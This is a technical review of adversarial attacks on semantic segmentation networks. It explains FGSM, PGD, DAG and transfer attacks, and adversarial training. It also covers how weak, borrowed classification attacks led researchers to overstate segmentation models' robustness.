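# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation: why attacks built for image classifiers fail, and how weak attacks overstated robustness

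## How segmentation models work and how attacks measure their robustness

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image, such as road, pavement, car or person in a photograph of a street. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but an adversarial attack, which deliberately alters a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, can make them get nearly every pixel wrong. A model's robustness is its performance under the worst attack of a given size. The exact worst case is infeasible to compute for networks of realistic size, so researchers estimate robustness by running attacks on the models. The published figure therefore depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the model.

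This dependence has caused considerable trouble in segmentation. The first attacks were borrowed from image classification, where a network gives a single label to a whole image, and they did little damage. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *TsallisPGD* that these attacks led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

### What the model computes

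A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A segmentation model takes this grid and returns another of the same width and height, with K numbers at every position, where K is the number of classes. These numbers are scores (the usual word is logits) and can take any value. The softmax function turns the scores at a pixel into probabilities:

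p_k = exp(u_k) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_K))

Here u_k is the score of class k. If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model labels the pixel with the class that has the highest probability.

Each pixel also has a correct class y, taken from a map that human annotators drew. The true-class probability, p_y, is the probability the model gives this class. An attack flips a pixel when it makes another class more probable than the correct one. The size of the gap doesn't affect the predicted label. A pixel with p_y = 0.2 may already be misclassified, in which case lowering p_y to 0.0001 doesn't make it any more wrong.

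Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures error. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, averaged over the pixels. Each pixel's loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would move it into a class of their choosing, and they found a change that was hard to see for every network and every sample they studied. In one set of pictures, the changes made the network classify every image as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with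 a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits barely legible, still left about half of them correctly classified.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes to an input can be enough. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and that the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases the score by εmn. No input moves by more than ε, but the total increase grows with n, and a colour image of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 input values. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

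The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any colour value of any pixel. In symbols, a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write the radius as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may move every value by up to eight steps. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) uses that radius throughout, following common practice, while *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) tests radii from 0.25/255 to 12/255.

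A radius is one part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out the other parts in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients through it, which show how each input value affects the loss. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to send images to the model and see its outputs. Evaluations mostly assume a white-box attacker, partly because nobody should count on keeping a design secret, and partly because robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not vice versa.

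An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Croce and colleagues show an example in which targeted attacks at 2/255 make an ordinary model label an entire scene as "grass" or "sky". Most measurements in the segmentation literature use untargeted attacks.

An attacker trying to fool a car's camera need not stay within eight steps of brightness, so the small-radius setting may not resemble a real threat. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is highly limited. They defend it as precise enough to make claims refutable, and argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

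### Two ways to pose an attack

Within this setting an attacker can ask two different questions. The more common one fixes the radius and looks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the correct map and L a loss that rises as the predictions get worse. Szegedy and colleagues asked the other question, which is how small a perturbation can be and still cause a given amount of damage. For a classifier the damage is a wrong label, but for a segmentation model someone has to choose how many pixels must be wrong. Halmosi and colleagues give the example of 99%.

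Robustness can be measured by how much damage an attack does within a fixed radius ε, or by the smallest perturbation that succeeds. For a classifier the two measures are nearly equivalent, because an attack at radius ε can succeed exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. They can disagree for segmentation, because a model can fail on some pixels and not others. For example, a model might misclassify 60% of its pixels at a tiny radius but 99% only at a very large one. It would then look weak at a small fixed radius, but strong when measured by the smallest perturbation that reaches 99%.

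### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The simplest answer to the fixed-radius question is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. The method is very fast because one pass through the network yields the gradient. It would also be optimal if the model were linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper on stronger attacks, stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and not to find the best perturbation.

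Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π clips the colour values so that each stays within ε of its original value. PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses a single gradient computed at the start.

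Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They examined how much its result depends on the starting point. In one experiment, they ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers that assign one label to each small image, attacked using the cross-entropy loss. They also wrote that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst example.

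PGD requires the user to choose the step size α, and a bad choice weakens the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has been poor, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

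Attacks of this kind also supply the main defence. In adversarial training, the training procedure attacks the current model at every update and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the parameters θ, with E denoting the average over images and their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with FGSM, which cut one network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In practice, training can only approximate the true maximum with the output of a particular attack, so a model trained against a weak attack may have learned to resist little beyond that attack.

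### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

The simplest measure of a segmentation model is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that it classifies correctly. Large regions dominate this measure, so researchers mostly report mean intersection over union (mIoU) instead. The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes.

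For example, an image might have 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. The model labels 88 of the road pixels correctly and the other 2 as pedestrian. It labels 6 of the pedestrian pixels correctly and the other 4 as road. Pixel accuracy is 94%. For road, the intersection is 88 and the union is 88 + 2 + 4 = 94, so the IoU is 93.6%. For the pedestrian, the intersection is 6 and the union is 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, so the IoU is 50%. The mIoU is the average of the two IoUs, 71.8%.

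Now suppose that an attack flips the 6 pedestrian pixels that the model had right, and nothing else.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 94% | 88% |
| Overlap for road | 88/94 = 93.6% | 88/100 = 88% |
| Overlap for pedestrian | 6/12 = 50% | 0/12 = 0% |
| mIoU | 71.8% | 44% |

After the attack, the pedestrian no longer appears in the predicted map. Pixel accuracy has dropped by 6 points and mIoU by almost 28. Robust accuracy and robust mIoU are the same measures computed on attacked images, as shown in the right-hand column of the table.

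In practice researchers do not compute mIoU image by image. They add up the intersections and unions over the whole test set and divide at the end, which has the awkward result that an attacker working on one image cannot calculate the quantity that the attack is supposed to lower. (Image-wise mIoU, which averages the overlaps of single images, is a separate measure.)

Evaluations also differ in whether they count pixels that annotators marked as background, and this choice can change the results a lot even without an attack. One model that Halmosi and colleagues trained entirely on attacked images gets 79.26% of pixels right on clean photographs when background is counted, and 40.59% when it is not. Croce and colleagues argue for counting background, since an attacker has no reason to spare it. Image size and cropping vary between papers too, so figures from different papers are seldom strictly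 comparable.

### Datasets and model families

Three collections of labelled images recur in this research. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs, with classes for objects such as people, animals and vehicles and a single background class for everything else. Cityscapes shows city streets from a moving car. ADE20K covers indoor and outdoor scenes with a much longer list of classes, and models score lower on it even without an attack.

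The models come from four families. PSPNet pools information over regions of several sizes, so a pixel's label can depend on the wider scene. DeepLabv3 covers a wider area by using filters that skip pixels at regular intervals. UPerNet merges features from several depths of the network. Segmenter cuts the image into patches and processes them with a transformer, the architecture used in modern language models. All four build on a backbone, a general-purpose image network usually trained first as a classifier.

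### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Take one image and one model. The true robust accuracy on that image is the lowest pixel accuracy that any perturbation within the radius can produce. An attack returns one such perturbation. The accuracy under it may equal the minimum or lie above it, but it cannot lie below. Averaging over many images preserves the inequality:

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

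The same holds for mIoU. Every measurement by attack is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. If a model still classifies 70% of pixels correctly under some attack, its true robust accuracy may be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between measured and true robustness the model's obscurity to the attack. They pointed out that it differs from the usual sampling error. Accuracy on clean test images is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise as the test set grows. Measured robustness can only err by being too high, and correcting that error requires a better attack rather than a larger test set. So when two valid attacks give different robustness figures for the same model, at the same radius and on the same images, the lower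 figure is more accurate, regardless of why the other attack fell short.

Running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image is therefore an easy way to tighten the bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explained why the choice has to be made for each image separately. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so a table listing the two results would suggest that the model is half robust, but keeping the worse result for each image leaves 0% accuracy.

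Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that none can work. Certified robustness avoids this difficulty by replacing the attack with a mathematical guarantee, but it has drawbacks of its own. Any other evaluation needs some evidence that the attack was a serious attempt. According to Athalye and colleagues, something is wrong with the attack if one step does better than many, if a much larger radius brings no more success, or if it still fails when the radius has no limit. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more active check, which is to plant an adversarial example in a near-copy of the defended model and see whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against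 the original model is little evidence of robustness.

### How image classification learned this

Some defences for image classifiers seemed robust only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients": they made the gradient useless to PGD, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no derivative, but did not remove the adversarial examples. Attacks designed to work around this broke six of the seven completely and the seventh in part. In the same month, Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion using attacks that need no gradient. Accuracy fell from 75% to under 10% for a defence on the small images of CIFAR-10, and from 75% to zero for one on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Adversarial training with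 PGD held up against the attacks in both studies.

According to *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), gradient attacks can also fail on networks with no added defence, for reasons that make those networks look more robust than they are.

The problem persisted after researchers became aware of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences, whose inventors had tried to design attacks against their own work. They concluded that such attacks need careful tuning to each defence and cannot be automated.

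Croce and Hein took the opposite course in the same year and built a standard test that needs no tuning. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a second loss, a method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box method based on random search. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Among models from recent papers without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of 49. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

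The choice of loss is a recurring issue in segmentation, and the second loss addresses a failure of cross-entropy. When a classifier is extremely confident, p_y is so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD stops changing the image. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein therefore built their loss from ratios of score differences, which such scaling leaves unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while APGD with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, left none. Averaged over 43 models, accuracy under attack was 54.84% for PGD with a good setting, 54.00% with the automatic step size, and 48.53% after changing the loss as well.

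RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust classifiers, still uses AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). For established models, the bounds on robustness now seem fairly tight, at least compared with 2018. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, and for eleven of them the results differ by 2.3 to 6.0 points.

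Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, though, not a final one, and it can still overestimate the robustness of new defences. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that adds a dummy class for each real class and converts dummy predictions back to the matching real class. AutoAttack pushes an image out of its true class and into the matching dummy class, so the final label is still correct. Yu and colleagues pushed images away from both classes at once, and the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

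## 2017 to 2021: The first attacks, and reports that segmentation models resist them

In the spring and summer of 2017, researchers published four attacks on segmentation networks. Three of the four targeted fully convolutional networks (FCNs), which use the layers of a classifier to produce a coarse map of class scores and then enlarge the map to the size of the image. All four attacks succeeded, and one cut a network's mIoU from 65% to 4%. The belief that segmentation models resist attack came from comparisons between network designs and from experiments in which a perturbation made for one model did little harm to another.

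### Attacks that choose the output

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to remove the pedestrians in a street scene from the predicted map while leaving everything else in place. To build a target map, they took the network's prediction for the clean image and gave every "person" pixel the label of the nearest pixel of another class. The attack then took small signed gradient steps, as PGD does, but to lower the cross-entropy for this target map rather than to raise the loss on the correct one. On Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, with a radius of about 10/255, it hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background.

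A perturbation of this kind works only for the image it was made for. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, the same four researchers (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) then looked for single noise patterns that would work on any image. They averaged the gradient over up to 2,975 training images at each of 60 steps, and tested the resulting patterns on images not used to make them. One pattern made the network output the same segmentation map of a street, whatever the photograph showed. At 10/255, 91.0% of the pixels took the attackers' chosen label, and 60.9% did even at 2/255. Another pattern, made to hide pedestrians in any scene, removed 92% of the person pixels at 10/255 but preserved only 86% of the background.

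Metzen and colleagues had not been sure that such patterns would exist. Each output pixel depends on a wide patch of the input, and the patches of neighbouring pixels overlap, so an attacker cannot choose the noise for each pixel separately. A change that pushes one pixel towards its target label may push another away. Cross-entropy makes this worse because the attack can keep lowering the loss by raising the model's confidence on pixels that already have their target label. Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for any pixel that already had its target label with a confidence above 0.75. An attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem because it has only one output to change.

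Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, objected to cross-entropy for another reason, which is that nobody judges a segmentation model by it. The measure that matters is mIoU, but mIoU changes in jumps as pixels switch class and has no useful gradient. Their substitute loss multiplies the true measure of error by a smooth term:

L = P(γ > g(y) − g(ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here g(y) is the network's score for the correct output, g(ŷ) is its score for the output it predicts, γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and ℓ is the error the attacker wants to raise, such as the loss in overlap. As the wrong output's score rises further above the correct one's, the probability approaches 1 and L approaches ℓ. The gradient contains the factor exp(−(g(y) − g(ŷ))²/2), so it approaches zero as the gap between the two scores widens. By contrast, the gradient of cross-entropy with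 respect to the correct score is largest when p_y is close to zero.

Houdini was tested on only one segmentation network, Dilation10, on Cityscapes. To halve the network's mIoU, Houdini needed a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30% smaller than the 0.0037 that cross-entropy needed. The advantage shrank to under 20% when both attacks ran to the end, and targeted attacks run to the end showed no advantage (0.0392 for Houdini against 0.0389 for cross-entropy). Cisse and colleagues also made the network's segmentation of a street scene show a cartoon minion. They did not report how much damage the two losses do to segmentation at an equal perturbation radius, the comparison most later evaluations use.

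### Dense Adversary Generation

The fourth attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), was designed to ruin the whole segmentation map. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed DAG, which treats each pixel as a separate classification problem and attacks them all together. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random permutation that gives every class a wrong partner, so that, for example, all dog pixels should become "train". Each pixel n then has a correct class y and a wrong class y′.
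2. Run the network and collect the set T of pixels that it still labels correctly.
3. For each pixel in T, take the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score, and sum over the set: r = Σ (∇u_y′ − ∇u_y).
4. Rescale r so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when T is empty or after 200 rounds.

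DAG leaves flipped pixels out of the sum, so they no longer influence the direction of the next step. That step can still flip them back, but DAG rebuilds the set of summed pixels in every round, which adds back any pixel that has returned to its correct label. The loss also uses raw scores rather than the log-probabilities used in cross-entropy, so a pixel's influence on the perturbation does not depend on how confident the network is about it.

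Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 736 images from Pascal VOC. It reduced the mIoU of an FCN built on VGG, a classifier made of a plain chain of layers, from 65.49% to 4.09%, and that of an FCN built on the older AlexNet from 48.04% to 3.98%. The attack took an average of 54 rounds on the first network and 32 on the second, and fewer than 1% of images still had correctly labelled pixels when it reached the limit on rounds. It left background pixels alone because this was easier to implement. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the VGG network's mIoU stayed at 65.47%. Shuffling does not change the size of the noise, so the damage came from its pattern.

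DAG's final perturbation is the sum of all its steps. The attack has no fixed radius, no size penalty in the loss and no projection to limit that sum, apart from the clipping that keeps colour values between 0 and 255. A colour value could in principle move by 27 steps out of 255 after 54 rounds, and by 100 after 200 rounds. The real perturbations were much smaller, about 0.003 in root-mean-square size, which is less than one step of 8-bit colour. They stay small because only the entry with the largest gradient moves by the full 0.5 in a round, and because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. However, DAG does not search for the smallest perturbation that would work. If it needs a large perturbation against some model, the model may be robust, or there may be a smaller perturbation that DAG did not find.

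### Which networks resist best

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the robustness of eight architectures, none of them adversarially trained. They used 346 validation images from Pascal VOC and the 500 from Cityscapes, with the Cityscapes images at half resolution. The networks' parameters took up between 1.5 megabytes (E-Net) and over 500 megabytes (Dilated-Net). Several networks came in two versions, one with a VGG backbone and one with ResNet, a classifier in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer.

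Arnab and colleagues ran four attacks borrowed from classification, at eight radii from 0.25/255 to 32/255: FGSM, a version of FGSM that steers each pixel's prediction towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and the iterative form of each. The iterative attacks changed every colour value by 1/255 per step. The main figures give the ratio of attacked to clean mIoU. The following absolute values, which they also published, are for Pascal VOC at 8/255.

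| Network (backbone) | Clean mIoU | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (VGG) | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN (ResNet) | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepLab v2, one scale (ResNet) | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepLab v2, three scales (ResNet) | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

ResNet versions were generally more robust than VGG versions. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images but not the most robust on this dataset. Size mattered little, since the tiny E-Net was about as vulnerable on Cityscapes as Dilated-Net. The version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three scales was the most robust, and Arnab and colleagues concluded that such networks should be preferred for now in safety-critical applications "due to their inherent robustness".

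That claim was about some segmentation networks relative to others. The study did not compare segmentation models with classifiers, and an mIoU of 21% at 8/255 is hardly robust in absolute terms. Later researchers interpreted the claim more broadly. For example, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) summarised it in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* as showing that segmentation models are inherently robust.

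Later critics, including Matyasko and colleagues, argue that FGSM and its relatives led researchers to overestimate robustness by a wide margin. The published tables support this, at least in part. Arnab and colleagues set the number of steps according to the radius, using a rule from classification that gives 10 steps at 8/255, 5 at 4/255 and 2 at 1/255. At 0.5/255 and below, the rule gives a single step, so the "iterative" attack is just FGSM and the two sets of results are identical. At 1/255, the two-step attack was weaker than one step of FGSM, leaving PSPNet with 51.1% mIoU on Pascal VOC rather than 48.9%.

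The same thing happened at the other end of the range. On Cityscapes at 32/255, FGSM cut PSPNet to 1.9%, while the iterative attack, with 36 steps, cut it only to 4.3%. Arnab and colleagues found this unexpected and suspected a property of the dataset. Athalye and colleagues would treat it as a symptom of a faulty attack. The FGSM images lie inside the same radius, so the iterative attack missed more damaging images that were within its reach. Nobody can tell from such results how much of a network's lead comes from its robustness and how much from an attack that happened to do badly against it.

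### Several scales, smoothing and masked gradients

DeepLab v2 owed its lead to the way it combines scales. It processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident of the three predictions for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation made at one size loses its effect at another, because convolutional networks respond differently when an image is resized. They confirmed this with the iterative least-likely-class attack at 8/255. A perturbation computed at full size left the full-size network with 15.5% of its clean mIoU, but the half-size network with 96.9%. A perturbation computed at half size did not reduce the full-size network's mIoU. Perturbations computed on all three scales together left the network with between 16.8% and 21.5% of its clean mIoU at every scale.

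Combining scales may help less than it seemed to. Arnab and colleagues repeated the experiment with a three-scale FCN. White-box FGSM at 8/255 left it with 47.8% of its clean mIoU, while a perturbation computed at the 75% scale alone left only 42.8%. A white-box attacker could have used the second perturbation, so the first figure overstates the model's robustness by at least five points. A plausible cause is that the model keeps only the most confident prediction at each pixel. Gradients flow only through the branch that made that prediction, so the attack doesn't account for other branches that may supply the output once that branch's confidence falls.

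Arnab and colleagues diagnosed this kind of failure in another component. Many segmentation systems of the time ended with a conditional random field (CRF), which encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to take the same label. An FCN with a CRF resisted untargeted attacks much better than the same FCN without one, because the CRF made the network overconfident and the gradient faded, as it does in overconfident classifiers. Average confidence was 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it. The smoothing itself did not explain the resistance, since stronger smoothing brought no more robustness. Perturbations computed on the plain FCN harmed the CRF version more than perturbations computed on the CRF version itself. Targeted attacks, whose loss starts high because the target label is so unlikely, harmed both versions about equally.

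The study also tested image transformations as defenses. Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG before passing it to DeepLab v2 raised mIoU from 15.5% to 47.7%, and blurring it raised mIoU to 43.5%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over random samples of the transformation, the two figures fell to 19.7% and 18.4%. The experiments on CRFs and compression thus showed that apparent robustness can disappear when the attack is adapted to the defense, an argument others later used against the study's ranking of networks.

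### From "attacks do not transfer" to "easy to transfer"

The other reason for confidence in segmentation models was that adversarial perturbations seemed not to transfer between them, as they often do between classifiers. Black-box attackers can rely on transfer by training or downloading a substitute model, attacking it, and hoping that the perturbation also works on the target.

In 2017, Xie and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between segmentation networks. A DAG perturbation made on a VGG-based FCN cut the mIoU of an FCN of the same design, trained on a somewhat larger set of images, from 67.09% to 16.36%. It cut a DeepLab network with a VGG backbone from 70.72% to 45.16%, but one with a ResNet backbone only from 76.11% to 73.98%. In the experiments of Arnab and colleagues, iterative perturbations made on full-size DeepLab v2 left a VGG-based FCN with 84.9% of its clean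 mIoU, compared with 15.2% under a direct attack. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) also reported low transfer and suggested that black-box attacks might be harder on segmentation than on classification.

In an early counterexample, Metzen and colleagues had added their universal pattern, made on an FCN, to images for PSPNet, and PSPNet's mIoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. Its output was wrong nearly everywhere, though it did not match the street map the attackers wanted (the overlap was only 9.5%). Perhaps a pattern that has to work on thousands of images depends less on the peculiarities of one network.

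Gu and colleagues studied transfer between models systematically in 2021, starting with the number of attack steps. An attack that runs for long enough may begin to exploit quirks of the substitute model that no other model shares. In their tests between classifiers, transfer always improved for a few steps and then got worse. With segmentation models, it depended on the backbone. Perturbations made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 began to lose their effect on other models after about five steps, while those made on the VGG-based FCN showed no such decline even after 10,000. Earlier tests had stopped far sooner than that. DAG in particular stops as soon as it fools the substitute, which is no use to someone attacking a different network.

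Gu and colleagues then based an attack on the scale effect that Arnab and colleagues had described. If perturbations fail because they fit one scale, the attack should use many, so their "dynamic scaling" randomly resizes the image and its label map in each step before computing the gradient. The table gives the target's mIoU on Pascal VOC, with a radius of 0.03 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or a little under 8/255.

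| Perturbation made on | Target | Clean | Fixed scale | Random scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (VGG-16) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 31.95 | 9.69 |
| FCN (VGG-16) | PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | FCN (VGG-16) | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 |

The last row shows that two networks with the same backbone are nearly the same target. The refutation rests on the other rows, where the attacker uses a network with a different architecture and backbone from the target's and still destroys most of the prediction.

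The weaker of these transfers, though, leave the target with around 20% mIoU, whereas a direct attack on PSPNet with ResNet-50 left 2%. In October 2025, Song, Zhou and colleagues still described transfer between segmentation models as poor in *SegTrans*, and they attributed this partly to context. A network that recognises a motorcycle can use it to infer that the shape on top is a rider, even if noise has corrupted the rider's pixels. They also found that networks attend to different parts of the same image, so a perturbation that fits one network may miss the parts another relies on.

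Their attack breaks up the context by dividing the image into a grid, keeping one random rectangle in each cell and blacking out the rest. Each step sums the gradients from several such copies, so the noise has to work without the full scene. Over four segmentation models and three backbones, Song and colleagues report an average gain of 8.55% in transfer success over the best earlier methods, with less than half the computation. This moderate gain suggests that the problem Gu and colleagues raised is still only partly solved. The dispute has limited bearing on measuring robustness, since evaluations mostly use white-box attacks.

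### Adversarial training that seemed to cost almost nothing

Until 2020 hardly anyone had tried to train a segmentation model to withstand attacks. In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made what they describe as the first comprehensive attempt. In their baseline, half the images in every batch are clean and the other half carry perturbations computed against the current network. The attack is the basic iterative method, which is PGD started from the clean image, with three steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean images were meant to protect ordinary accuracy but did so only partly, and on Cityscapes the baseline lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU by 5.6 points.

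Xu and colleagues attributed the loss to pixels near a decision boundary. An attack changes the predicted class of some pixels but not others. For the pixels that change, the network's representations of the clean and attacked versions differ greatly, and they argued that training is harder when one set of output layers must learn both at once. Their method, DDC-AT, therefore gives the network three output branches on a shared backbone.

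The main branch handles all pixels of attacked images, plus the clean pixels whose predictions stay the same under attack. An auxiliary branch handles the remaining clean pixels. A third branch, the mask branch, learns to tell the two groups of clean pixels apart, with training labels made by comparing the network's predictions before and after the attack. As training goes on, the predictions for pixels in the auxiliary branch become harder to change, and these pixels gradually move to the main branch until almost all of them are there. After training, Xu and colleagues remove the two extra branches, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

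They reported the following mIoU for PSPNet under white-box attacks.

| Training | VOC clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | Cityscapes clean | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 74.6 | 2.1 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 | 69.0 | 25.8 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 | 71.7 | 28.7 |

On Pascal VOC, the network gained 28 points of mIoU under the six-step attack and lost less than one point on clean images. On Cityscapes, it lost nearly three points on clean images. DeepLabv3 behaved similarly. These losses were small by the standards of image classification, where robustness usually reduces accuracy considerably. DDC-AT's advantage over the simple baseline is less certain. At six steps on Pascal VOC it was 5.9 points, and the standard deviation between training runs was 4.0 points for DDC-AT and 3.2 for the baseline.

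How much these results show depends on the strength of the attacks. The main test used the same attack as training, with one to seven steps instead of three. Two steps of 0.01 cannot reach the permitted radius of 0.03, so the 75.6% figure is for a smaller perturbation than the other columns. Xu and colleagues also tried longer runs and found that 10 or 20 steps changed mIoU by at most 2.5 points compared with six. They took the long-run results as a lower bound on performance under attack, but these results are upper bounds. Even when more steps no longer change the predictions, an attack with another loss or step size might still reduce mIoU further.

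They also tried other attacks from the classification literature, which turned out to be weaker. DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation by treating the network as locally linear, left DDC-AT with 61.2% on Pascal VOC. But it also left the undefended PSPNet with 40.3%, while six ordinary attack steps left that network with 5.4%, so DeepFool was a weak test of robustness.

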